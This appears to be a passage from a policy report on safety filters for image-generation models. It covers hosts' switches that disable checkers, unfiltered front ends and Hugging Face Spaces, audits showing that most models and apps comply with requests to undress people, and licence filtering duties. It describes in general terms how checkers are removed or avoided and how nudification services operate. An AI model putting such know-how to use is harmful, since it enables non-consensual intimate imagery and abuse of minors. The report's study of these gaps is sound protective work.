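Eachlabs' July page had no warning about child safety. By 21 November, the company had added that turning off the explicit-content filter "never turns off child-safety rules", and that it may refuse or report a request whatever the setting. Eachlabs' *Acceptable use policy* (2026), dated 3 September, prohibits CSAM, NCII, and synthetic media of real people made without legally required consent. It also prohibits attempts to bypass safety filters, which presumably does not include using a switch that Eachlabs itself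 documents. The policy does not generally ban sexual pictures of invented adults, but the builder must also follow the terms of the model's supplier.

Like fal, Eachlabs has a field for identifying the end user, and Eachlabs requires it on every request. The `safety_identifier` must identify the real person "at the end of your chain of customers" and stay the same across that person's requests. Eachlabs forbids email addresses and phone numbers, even hashed. This is sensible because someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

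Eachlabs does not forward the identifier to the model's provider. If the provider notices an abusive picture, it has to ask Eachlabs, which can find the identifier and ask the builder. Only the builder can connect the identifier to a person. Each extra company in the chain slows the inquiry and adds another point where it can fail.

An aggregator could weaken fal's authorisation. fal approves accounts, and an aggregator may send many builders' requests through one account. If fal authorised that account, builders fal had never reviewed could use the permission, unless the aggregator reviewed them itself.

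## Front ends and shared demos that run without a checker

An application builder needs a disable switch only if the host has installed a checker. Much open-weight software has no checker, so people who run it get unfiltered images without changing any setting, and they may not know they could have added a checker.

Suppose someone takes a colleague's photograph from a company website and asks an image-editing model for a nude version. One app sends the request to a paid host with the checker turned off. Another runs the same model on a server that never had a checker. With the same settings and seed, both apps produce the same picture, and the harm to the colleague is the same.

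A builder who turns off the safety checker on a hosted model is using a switch that the host chose to offer. The host can record every request that uses the switch and can restrict it for all customers at once, as fal did in 2026. When a front end or shared demo runs without a checker, whoever set up the server may never have thought about filtering. The requests don't show that the checker is missing, and no company can add one to every such server, so each person who runs one has to add a checker.

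### Front ends built for one user

Two of the best-known front ends, ComfyUI and Stable Diffusion web UI (usually called AUTOMATIC1111, after its author's username), do not run the 2022 checker by default. Early versions of AUTOMATIC1111 had a filter for explicit pictures that was off unless the user turned it on. The project later moved this filter into an optional extension, which replaces flagged pictures with black ones.

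ComfyUI users connect boxes called nodes that each perform one step, such as loading the model or saving the picture. The standard set of nodes has no safety checker, but volunteers have written add-on nodes that run one.

These defaults are reasonable for a hobbyist working alone, who can decide which pictures to keep. The hobbyist could delete any checker anyway, because the code of both front ends is public. But a checker that was on by default would still filter pictures for the many people who never change a setting.

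The defaults are harder to defend when other people use the same installation. Both front ends can run on a rented server and take requests over the internet, and whoever sets one up this way becomes a host using software whose defaults suit a single user.

ComfyUI can also send requests to paid models on other companies' machines, and those companies' filters then apply as usual.

### The warning in diffusers

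Hugging Face's diffusers library logs a warning when a developer loads the pipeline for the first Stable Diffusion without its safety checker. The warning refers to the model's licence conditions and includes the instruction "do not expose unfiltered results in services or applications open to the public". The diffusers team and Hugging Face strongly recommend keeping the checker on wherever the public can use the model, and advise turning it off only to analyse how the network behaves or to audit its results.

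This warning is stricter than Replicate's advice to its API customers, but the pipeline runs normally after printing it, and the app's visitors never see the log.

The warning also appears only when someone removes the checker from a pipeline that expects one, such as an older model's. The pipelines for the newer SDXL and FLUX models never had one, so a developer who puts either model in a public app gets unfiltered pictures and no warning.

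### Checking the code of popular Spaces

Hugging Face also runs Spaces, a service where anyone can publish a small app that others can use in a web browser. Many of these apps are free demos of image models. By July 2026 the platform had 1.5 million Spaces and more than 2.9 million models.

That month, as the European Union moved towards banning nudification systems, the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) looked for filters in the code of popular Spaces, tested the models behind some of them, and recorded what visitors to their own Spaces asked for.

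For the code review, they collected the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks on 25 June 2026, up to 100 per task. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to check the code of those that produced images or video for any moderation. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan put the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500 in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

Only 3 per cent of the Spaces, or about 15, showed evidence of moderating their outputs, typically with Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker. None moderated prompts or uploaded pictures.

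The review could miss moderation that happens outside a Space's own code. Some Spaces pass requests to another company's service, which may filter them. The language model could also misclassify a Space, as Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge. But even if the review had missed two out of every three Spaces with output moderation, the true share would be only 9 per cent.

The 3 per cent figure covers popular public Spaces that produce images or video for any purpose, so it is not an estimate for all 1.5 million. The review also left out private Spaces and those that restrict access.

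### Testing the models

A missing filter would matter less if the models themselves could not produce nudity, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models too. They identified the models behind the top Spaces in Hugging Face's image-editing category, using the site's default ranking. They then gave nine models an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a short, direct request to undress her. Using an AI-generated woman meant the test did not produce a nude picture of a real person.

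Seven of the nine models complied. The researchers did not disguise the request or try to get round any safeguards. WIRED reported that the tools were mostly presented as general image editors, so a visitor would not need to find a specialised "nudify" service. Leonie Oehmig, who studies deepfake abuse at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told the magazine that many image models were trained on sexual pictures from the internet and can produce explicit content unless somebody adds safety mechanisms.

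The researchers tested only nine models and chose them for their prominence, so the results don't show how common this ability is across the platform. The two models that did not comply might respond differently to other wording, since the test used only one prompt. The seven successes do show that most of the leading models had no weight-level safeguard able to stop even an undisguised request.

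### A week of requests

No public collection of requests to Spaces existed, so Bouchaud and Semenzin made one. They published image-editing Spaces that looked functional but generated no images. When a visitor submitted a picture and a prompt, the Space recorded both and returned a generic error message.

The researchers did not present these Spaces as tools for sexual content, and they told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no right to use. They kept no account names, IP addresses or other identifying data. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 submissions from one week, in 33 languages.

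To limit their own exposure to the material, they had Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that processes text and images, classify the submissions, and they checked some of its decisions by hand. The submission counts below are estimates calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of submission | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Seeks to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
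| Targets a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involves a recognisable individual, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

About 61 per cent of all submissions were attempts to undress or sexualise the person shown, and 95 per cent of those people were women. The rest included ordinary requests such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. If a working Space had fulfilled the requests that targeted minors, it would have produced around 53 pieces of CSAM in a week.

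Because few of the people shown were famous, a filter that recognises public figures would miss nearly all of these requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the others were real people and how many were AI-generated, so the 655 requests are not a count of attempts to make NCII.

The researchers call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, and one that did would probably receive a larger share of sexual requests. But the figure could be too high for an ordinary image editor, partly because every visitor got an error. Somebody who wanted to remove a background might leave after one failure, while somebody who suspected a hidden filter might reword a sexual request several times. Removing duplicates would not remove the reworded versions.

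The researchers chose not to identify visitors, which protected people's privacy but left no way to tell how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. The share of requests that were sexual can therefore differ from the share of visitors who made them. If, for example, 100 visitors each made one ordinary request and 50 each made five differently worded sexual requests, 250 of the 350 requests (71 per cent) would be sexual, although only a third of the visitors had made any.

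The classification adds more uncertainty. Gemma had to estimate age from a picture or a description, which is difficult near 18, and Bouchaud and Semenzin give no error rate for its decisions. The study also covers only one platform for one week. It still establishes that general-purpose image editors on Hugging Face attract hundreds of such requests within days, without any advertising for that use, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

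### Hugging Face's policy and its reply

Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited this use. It forbids sexual content created "without explicit consent" or used for harassment, and any sexual content involving minors. Yet Bouchaud and Semenzin also found Spaces and models made for undressing people, and user posts comparing undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

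Hugging Face has often removed such material only after journalists pointed it out. In July 2025, reporters for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent it the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and it removed some of them. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described many others still on the site, none with an age check. Enforcement also looked uneven for models marketed for cyberattacks. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company had removed one such model and left similar ones up.

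AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing and included some of the company's feedback. WIRED reported in one version of its article that Hugging Face did not answer questions about moderation. Hassan's letter, dated two days after the article, cites WIRED as the source for a reply from the company, so Hugging Face may have responded after the article first appeared. According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopt safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

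Bouchaud disagrees. He told WIRED that the company "can easily filter what is coming in and coming out".

Both positions are probably too strong. Space developers write their own programs, and some send pictures to outside services, so a single filter that could handle every Space's traffic would be very hard to build. But many Spaces use Gradio, Hugging Face's tool for building apps, which has standard components for uploading and displaying pictures. The company could add a checker to those components or require one in popular image editors. This would miss some Spaces and use computing time, but it would cover far more than 3 per cent of them.

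Hugging Face could also test Spaces without reading every visitor's prompts. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can generate NCII. The group ran it on Spaces and found some that could. Hugging Face would have to repeat such tests, because an author can change a Space after it passes. It would also have to decide whether to remove general-purpose editors that failed or to require a filter, which would keep them available to people who use them for ordinary work.

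Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that within days France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content. Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain by 20 August what it had tried, which technical limits it had met and how many tools it had removed.

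### Who can add a filter to a Space

Hassan also asked what role Hugging Face, a Space's author and the model's developer each play in preventing misuse. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) tells companies that buy AI tools that the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company running the model may all be different parties.

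The model developer controls the weights and the licence. It could have made the seven models less able to undress people, but it cannot install a filter in someone else's Space.

A Space's author has the same role as an application builder on a paid host, choosing the model and writing the code that handles visitors' requests, so adding a checker may take only a few lines. Many authors are volunteers showing off a new model, with no customers or moderation staff. Bouchaud told WIRED that only Space authors can currently add safeguards, and that most don't.

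Hugging Face is a host like Replicate because it provides the machines for many Spaces, but it leaves the code that runs the models to the Spaces' authors. It still decides which Spaces to rank highly, which to remove and what conditions to set for publishing. If a Space sends requests to another company's model, that company controls any filter on its own machines, and the Space's author controls any disable switch the company offers.

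The person in the picture has no control over whether a Space runs a safety checker. *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, links to the company's form for reporting content that violates its policies. But a victim who finds a fake nude on social media usually has no way of knowing which Space produced it. Even if the victim finds out and Hugging Face removes the Space, the person who made the picture still has a copy.

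## Arguments for and against offering the switch

Replicate offers a switch to disable the safety checker because the checker makes mistakes and builders may prefer their own. Two further arguments for the switch are that some explicit pictures are lawful and useful, and that anyone a host refuses can run the same weights at home.

### Harmless pictures that the checker blocks

The argument from errors has three premises: the checker blocks harmless pictures, this harms builders, and turning the checker off is the right remedy. There is good evidence for the first premise. Replicate acknowledges it, and Rando and colleagues showed it with a swimsuit prompt. The harm to builders is harder to judge without an error rate for ordinary customers.

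The weakest premise in the case for the switch is that builders need to remove the checker, since they could generate the picture again with a new seed. If each attempt at the swimsuit picture had the same 8 in 15 chance of being blocked, three attempts in a row would all be blocked only about 15 per cent of the time.

Retrying doesn't help the museum shop, because its Venus is nude in every version. The checker correctly detects the nudity, but its rule wrongly treats all nudity as unacceptable. A classifier that detected nudity better would block the statue even more reliably. The shop needs a different rule, such as a written policy for a classifier like Mistral's.

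An appeal to the host could also work, but visitors expect a poster within seconds, so the shop would have to appeal once about classical statues in general. The host could then relax the rule for the shop's account.

Someone defending the switch could reply that new classifiers and appeals take money and staff, while the switch already works. That is a fair point for a small host, but the switch also lets through pictures that the checker correctly blocks.

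A host could instead run the checker on every picture and return its verdict without blocking anything. The shop would get its statue, and the host would still see which accounts produce large numbers of explicit pictures. A builder could ignore the verdict, so this wouldn't prevent abuse by itself, but false positives would no longer block pictures. The checker's errors therefore justify some way around a block, but not turning off the check altogether.

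### Builders who install their own checker

Replicate's other reason depends on builders replacing its checker with one that suits their product at least as well. This is plausible for a careful builder, who knows what its users ask for. If the builder ran both checkers, a harmless picture would also have to pass both.

*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) is the best available test of what app developers do. A face-swap app puts the face from one photograph onto the body in another, usually as a joke between friends. The researchers searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They kept the 155 that worked and let the user supply both pictures.

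They then tested each app by hand with four pairs of AI-generated pictures. Each pair had one picture of a clothed person, whose face the app was to use, and one of a nude body. The pairs covered men and women with lighter and darker skin. The researchers uploaded the pictures as an ordinary user would, without trying to get round any safeguard, and recorded whether the app made the swap.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
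|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 | 41 | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some | 7 | 9 | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 | 20 | 30 (19%) |

None of the apps advertised nudification in its store description. Some warned users against explicit material and then made the swap anyway. The researchers found no link between whether an app had a filter and its popularity or terms of service, so a host could not use either to tell which builders have filters.

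Of the 16 apps that blocked only some of the swaps, eight failed only on people with darker skin and three failed only on people with lighter skin. These numbers are small, but they show why one test picture isn't enough to establish that a replacement works. Reface, one of the 16, has more than 100 million Android installs and failed on the darker-skinned man.

Google requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent prohibited content, while Apple has no such specific rule. Daffalla and colleagues suggest this may be one reason apps in Google's store did better. But 59 per cent of those apps still allowed every nude swap, so a written requirement is not enough.

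The audit shows that a host can't assume app developers will add a filter without being made to, but it does not directly measure what Replicate's customers do. Daffalla and colleagues did not establish which companies' machines the apps used, or whether any developer had turned off a host's checker. Builders who use a disable switch could be more careful than the developers in the audit, because some turn off the host's checker after installing a better one, or less careful, because others turn it off to sell explicit pictures.

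Most hosts that offer a switch don't appear to verify that a customer has a replacement for the safety checker. Stability AI is the exception and requires evidence of one.

Even a host that verified its customers might not know who is using its models. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Five sold access through an API, which let other businesses offer the same service under their own names. A host's customer could likewise resell access to other companies, each with its own users and possibly no filter.

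### Lawful uses and pictures of real people

One argument for offering the switch is that some people have good, lawful reasons to make pictures the checker blocks, and need the switch to do so. The first claim is easy to accept. Daffalla and colleagues cite research in which creators of sexual content used open models such as Stable Diffusion, and they note that explicit pictures made with the subject's consent remain legal in the United States.

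These uses differ in whether they involve an identifiable real person, which is what makes NCII possible.

| Use | Does it need an identifiable real person? |
|---|---|
| Erotic fiction and invented characters | No |
| Statues and figure studies | Usually not, unless the artist is portraying a particular model |
| Anatomy teaching | No |
| Showing a patient the likely result of surgery | Yes |
| An adult performer's own pictures | Yes, the performer |
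| Testing safeguards | No |

The audit of face-swap apps is an example of research that needed nude pictures. The researchers took the nude pictures from a website of AI-generated pornography, after concluding that this posed less risk to real people than the alternatives. They made the clothed pictures with FLUX.2.

Most of the uses in the table could therefore continue if a host relaxed its checker only for pictures of invented people. A simple way to do this would be to allow the switch for text-only requests and refuse it for requests that include an uploaded photograph. This would let an illustrator work on a novel without the checker and prevent apps from using the host to turn photographs of real people into nude images.

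One objection is that people can make a picture of a real person without uploading a photograph, by adding a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that teaches a model a particular style or face. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied models shared on a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where users request sexual pictures. Of 1,451 models whose publishers described them as explicit, 864 were LoRAs for particular people, almost all female celebrities.

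A host would therefore have to refuse the switch for customers' own LoRAs too, or review each one first. Replicate currently offers the switch on a FLUX model that accepts add-on weights. Even with both restrictions, a text prompt could produce a lookalike of anyone famous enough to appear in the training data. That is a much smaller risk than accepting any photograph, particularly since about 75 per cent of the requests in Cui and colleagues' study were for people who weren't celebrities.

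The surgeon and the performer would still need an exception, and the host would have to verify consent in their cases. Gibson and colleagues point to methods that the adult industry already uses, including checking identity documents for a performer's age, reviewing uploads manually, and repeatedly comparing faces with verified identities. None of the 20 nudification sites did any of this. Ten mentioned consent, but a user could meet their requirements by ticking a box or just continuing.

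Such checks would require a host to store sensitive identity records, which creates a privacy risk. A host could reasonably decide that too few customers need explicit pictures of real people to justify the checks, and refuse to generate any, although some legitimate customers would lose out. Lawful uses are a good reason to offer explicit generation in some form, but most of them don't need a switch that also works on photographs of strangers.

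### People who could run the weights at home

The last argument would make the others unnecessary if it succeeded. It has three premises:

1. Anyone can download the weights and run them without a filter.
2. People whom a host's filter stops would do so.
3. The filter therefore prevents no harm.

The first premise is close to true for still pictures. According to Cui and colleagues, SDXL needs a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, which many gaming computers have, while the open video model Wan 2.1 needs 24 GB. The software is free, and beginners can follow written guides to use it.

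People also use these models for abuse on a large scale. Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues counted 24,105 sexual pictures and videos on the 4chan board that they classed as AI-made depictions of real people. A commercial detector attributed 42 per cent of the fully generated pictures to the Stable Diffusion family and 15 per cent to FLUX. The detector can suggest which model made a picture, but not whether the model ran on a home computer, a paid host or a nudification site.

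The second premise has much less support. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests for somebody else to make a picture or video, and matched only 23 per cent of them to a result. They describe the people asking as generally lacking the skill to do it themselves. Just 61 users posted about a fifth of all the material.

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found an even larger gap in another 4chan community, where only 3.7 per cent of requests for pictures or tools were fulfilled. Most requests went unfulfilled in both communities, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Cui and colleagues looked for the same face anywhere in a discussion, while Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text and counted direct replies.

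Some people who ask for a picture could make it themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes people who post such requests publicly to humiliate the woman concerned, which a picture made in private would not do. Some beginners also learn to make the pictures. Among 172 named users who posted generated material in Medeiros and colleagues' data, 71 had started in another role, and 40 of those had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught others. More than 95 per cent of posts were anonymous, so these users may not be typical.

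#### What the paid services show

Some people pay websites to run image models for them, which suggests that running one at home is not easy enough for everyone. In 2024, the nudification sites that Gibson and colleagues studied charged an average of $0.31 a picture on their cheapest paid plans, and as little as $0.06. Seventeen of the 20 accepted cryptocurrency, and eight paid affiliates a share of revenue for bringing in customers.

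The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites still in the trade, which together averaged 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That total probably counts people more than once if they used several sites, and many visitors never pay. Sites typically charged $0.10 to $0.50 for each picture or video. Some displayed familiar card logos but routed payments through a cryptocurrency company, which makes it harder for card companies to cut them off.

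These services also advertise heavily to people who have never run a model. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane traced about 45,000 apparently automated accounts on X that promoted a single service. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that Apple's and Google's app stores directed users to nudification apps through search results and ads. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that by June 2026 the stores no longer showed such apps for the search terms it had tried.

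Many people rely on somebody else's machines, and whether a host's switch affects them depends on how the services they use run their models. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says that nudification tools are typically built on models such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX. It also traced the companies that deliver the tools' websites and found that Cloudflare delivered 104 of the 181. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a review of 85 sites by the publication Indicator, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered 62 of them. But delivering a web page is a different service from running an image model, and neither count measures how many operators buy images from a host with the safety checker off.

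An operator that lost access to such a host could rent its own machines, and its prices are high enough to allow this. Black Forest Labs charges from $0.009 a picture for its model designed to run on consumer graphics cards. Suppose the operator's own machines cost five times as much, or $0.045 a picture. If it charged $0.10 and paid an affiliate 40 per cent, it would still have about $0.015 left for its other costs. Removing the switch would therefore be a nuisance to an established service but probably wouldn't end it. It would be a bigger obstacle to someone starting a service without the skill to run a model.

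#### What happens when access changes

xAI's chatbot Grok shows how much convenience matters. Stable Diffusion's weights had been free for more than three years when, in December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Ding and colleagues cite a count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. Most of the people responsible could have looked for another tool earlier, but Grok let them do it by replying to a post.

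xAI restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the start of April, most of them from late December to 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Press attention was fading at the same time, so the safeguards may not explain the whole fall, and some users may have moved to other tools.

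Other closures had mixed results. In spring 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in discussion of such tools on 4chan that July and August and suggest that some of the sharing had moved there. Sixty-three per cent of the explicit models that Cui and colleagues found on one archive had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title.

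Once a host removes the switch, customers who rely on its machines can no longer generate unchecked images, whereas someone who has copied the model file still can. Removing the switch may more closely resemble the closure of Mr.DeepFakes, a sexual deepfake site with more than 650,000 users that shut down in May 2025 after a company withdrew an essential service. Ding and colleagues caution that the effect of such a closure on abuse elsewhere is hard to determine without shared records over time.

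The argument that people can run the weights at home also weakens the argument that the switch is needed for lawful uses. If running the weights is so easy that a host's filter stops no abusers, most artists can do it too, and refusing them the switch does them little harm. The filter will stop some abusers if running the weights is difficult enough to burden artists. The evidence favours this second view. A host's filter does little to stop skilled users, does more to stop people who want a quick result, and has an unknown effect on commercial services.

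### What a host would have to measure

Much of what remains unknown is in the hosts' own records, or would be if they collected it.

| Open question | How a host could answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the checker block harmless pictures? | Have people label random samples of blocked and passed pictures, and compare results by subject and skin tone |
| Do builders replace the checker? | Send test pictures of invented people through the products of randomly chosen customers who use the switch |
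| How many unfiltered requests involve real people? | Count those with an uploaded photograph or a LoRA, then review a sample |
| Does closing the switch reduce abuse? | Close it for randomly chosen accounts first, and compare explicit output and abuse reports with the other accounts |

To compare explicit output, the host would have to keep running the checker on pictures from accounts that had turned it off, and record the results without blocking anything. Reviewing samples also means looking at customers' pictures, so the host would need clear terms that allow this and strict limits on who can see the pictures.

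fal's change in 2026 offers a rougher test. fal could count how many accounts had been turning the checker off before it required authorisation, how many of those then applied, and how many left. A customer who left without applying might have been running an abusive service, or might simply have found another host easier, so the count would need follow-up.

A host could also compare its customer list with the nudification sites that researchers have identified, which would be the most direct way to find out whether such services depend on its switch. A match would be strong evidence that they do, but finding none would prove little, because the owners of 144 of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 181 sites had hidden their names from public registration records.

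## Licence terms that require filtering

A model's developer can't keep a safety checker running on other people's machines, but it can require filtering in the licence, the contract people accept when they download the model or buy the right to use it.

Licences for image models pass responsibility to builders in three main ways. A use ban forbids certain results, such as NCII, so a builder without a safety checker complies as long as nobody generates a forbidden image. A filtering duty requires a precaution, so a builder can breach it even if users request only harmless images. An indemnity requires the builder to cover the developer's losses, such as legal costs and damages if someone sues the developer over a fake nude. It does not directly prevent misuse, though the prospect of paying may make the builder more careful.

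### Clause 4 of the commercial terms

Black Forest Labs sells licences to businesses that want to run its [dev] models on their own machines. Prices started at $999 a month when it released FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context [dev]*. The contract for customers outside the European Union is Black Forest Labs' *FLUX [dev] Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025).

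Clause 4 requires the customer either to maintain filters to prevent "unlawful or infringing content" or to make sure that pictures are reviewed for such content before anyone distributes or displays them. A card company whose staff check every design before printing therefore needs no filter. An app that shows users a picture within seconds has no time for staff review, so in practice it needs a filter.

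The clause requires a filter for unlawful pictures, but a nudity checker blocks some lawful pictures and misses some unlawful ones. A museum shop may turn off a checker that blocks lawful pictures of a marble Venus and still comply, provided that it has another filter for unlawful pictures. A shop that leaves the 2022 checker on may still be in breach, because that checker cannot recognise a copied cartoon character or a forged trademark. The clause also sets no minimum accuracy, so it is unclear how accurate a filter must be to comply.

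Black Forest Labs does not promise that its models will work with the customer's filter, and the customer must acknowledge that the company has "no control" over that filter. But the same clause lets the company require customers to use filters that it provides or endorses, without accepting any liability for them.

The indemnity in clause 4 covers claims based on any image that the customer or its end users make, whether the customer ran no filter or ran a good one that missed the image.

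An indemnity is also worth only what the builder can pay. Suppose a court awards €200,000 against the developer, which has spent another €50,000 on lawyers. If the builder has only €10,000 in the bank, the developer would still bear €240,000 of the loss. The businesses most likely to skip filtering may also be the least able to pay.

Under Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* (2025), which form part of the same contract, the customer also gives up its own claims against the company over pictures, content filtering and "the failure to implement adequate content filtering". A builder that relied on a filter from Black Forest Labs and lost money when it failed would be unlikely to recover the loss. For any claims that remain, the terms cap the company's total liability at $100 or the customer's last six months of payments, whichever is greater.

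Customers in the European Union get somewhat better terms. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) keep the filtering duty and the indemnity, but allow the company to impose only "reasonable" filters. The company's *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026) repeat the release but preserve liability for intent, gross negligence and negligent injury to life, body or health, so the release probably doesn't cover those cases.

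### Checking that customers filter

Black Forest Labs' commercial terms require customers to report data about their use of the model, such as how many images they generate, and the company may make them install software that reports this data. An image count is useful for billing but doesn't show whether a filter ran. The clause is probably broad enough for the company to ask for filtering records too.

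On its model card for FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs warns that it may approach known deployers at random to verify that they use filters or manual review. This is a sensible way to enforce that requirement, but it can't reach deployers the company doesn't know about. The company also doesn't say how many deployers it has approached or how many failed.

If the developer ends a licence, the customer must delete the model and any modified versions. The developer has to rely on the customer to comply or a court to enforce the requirement.

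### Hosts need a separate agreement

Clause 2 of the commercial terms allows a customer to build the model into its own application, but not to resell the model or offer it to others through an API. Replicate and fal offer the model through APIs, so they need a different contract. Black Forest Labs directs such companies to its sales team.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026) set a similar limit on the company's own API. A customer may not set up an endpoint through which other businesses use the models in their products, so an aggregator would need special permission here too. Ordinary customers must also run "reasonable content screening mechanisms" on what their users submit, even though Black Forest Labs filters prompts and uploads itself.

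It is fairly clear that hosts have permission. Cloudflare's *Partnering with Black Forest Labs to bring FLUX.2 [dev] to Workers AI* (2025) announced one such arrangement, and Particle.news' *Black Forest Labs Debuts FLUX.2, Advanced Image Models With Open Weights* lists Replicate, fal and several others as partners. It is unclear from the announcements whether a host must filter or may let its customers turn the filter off, and the contracts don't appear to be public.

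Invoke, which ran an image-generation platform, has published the terms it passes on to its customers. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) state that Black Forest Labs licenses the model to Invoke. Customers may use the model only inside the platform and may not connect other people to it through an API. They are responsible for their images, and they indemnify both Invoke and Black Forest Labs.

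These terms ban certain uses and include an indemnity, but they don't require the customer to filter. That makes sense for Invoke, which operated the model and could run a filter itself. It also means liability can pass down the chain to a customer without any duty to take precautions.

Invoke's terms don't show whether Black Forest Labs allows Replicate's free switch, because Invoke's customers had no API access. Black Forest Labs lists Replicate as a place to use its models, and Replicate documents the switch publicly, so Black Forest Labs has probably agreed to it or tolerated it. If it objected, it would have to enforce a contract with a business partner that brings its models to customers.

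### The free licences

Hobbyists and researchers can use the [dev] models without paying. The original Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* banned unlawful uses and violations of other people's rights, and included an indemnity. It did not require filtering or mention CSAM or NCII.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* names both kinds of material and requires filters or review, in much the same words as clause 4. It also extends the indemnity to a user's failure to filter. Any breach ends the licence automatically.

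The newer licence phrases filtering as a condition, allowing a person to use the model "if" they filter or review. Under American law, which governs this licence, breaking a condition of a copyright licence can be copyright infringement, while breaking an ordinary promise is only a breach of contract. An infringement claim could give the developer stronger remedies, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

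People who accepted the original licence may not be bound by the filtering requirement, because under that licence changes applied only if both sides signed them in writing. Black Forest Labs has since removed that provision. The company could still end the original licences by giving notice, and anyone who downloads a newer model has to accept the terms that come with it.

A hobbyist who runs FLUX.2 [dev] at home in ComfyUI without a checker can probably comply with the licence by reviewing images before sharing them. A public demo that immediately shows visitors unfiltered images does not comply. The licence also excludes "direct interactions" with end users from its definition of non-commercial use, so a public demo may need a commercial licence even if it has a filter.

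The FLUX.2 [dev] page on Hugging Face listed 69 Spaces that used the model. If they moderate images about as rarely as the popular Spaces AI Forensics reviewed, only about two have an output filter. Some may pass requests to a paid host or hold another licence, but many of the rest would be breaching the model's licence.

### The same family under two licences

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [schnell], one of the models that Replicate hosts with a switch that disables the safety checker, under the Apache licence. This standard open-source licence allows commercial use, bans no particular images and requires no filter. Users owe an indemnity only in narrow cases, such as when they offer others a warranty and the original developer suffers a loss because of it.

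Black Forest Labs released the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] model, the 4B, under the Apache licence and the larger 9B under a non-commercial licence. The card reproduced in its *FLUX.2 klein 4b fp8* requires filters or manual review for the 9B but only "encourage[s]" them for the 4B. Both models can edit uploaded photographs, so the people pictured need protection from either one.

The distinction follows the developer's policy of using licences that prohibit unlawful misuse for its "most capable open models". An Apache licence also makes a small model easier for businesses to adopt. But a less capable model may still generate convincing nude images, even if its safety training makes this harder.

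The 9B model card reproduced in *FLUX.2 klein base 9B GGUF* lists non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an out-of-scope use, but adds that nothing on the card restricts or modifies the licence. This makes little difference for the 9B, because its licence bans NCII anyway. By the same reasoning, a list of forbidden uses on the card of an Apache-licensed model would be a request rather than a contractual ban.

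Builders also can't infer a model's licence from its name. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein under another licence, the FLUX Kommunity License.

The first Stable Diffusion was released under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which bans uses such as exploiting minors and harassing people. Anyone who hosts the model for others must include those bans in their own terms. The licence doesn't require a safety checker, although a builder could easily mistake the warning in the diffusers library for a licence term.

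| Licence | Use bans | Filtering duty | Indemnity for ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Yes | No | No |
| Original FLUX.1 [dev] non-commercial | Yes | No | Yes |
| FLUX non-commercial v2.1 | Yes, naming CSAM and NCII | Filter or review | Yes, including failure to filter |
| FLUX [dev] commercial | Yes | Filter or review | Yes, including failure to filter |
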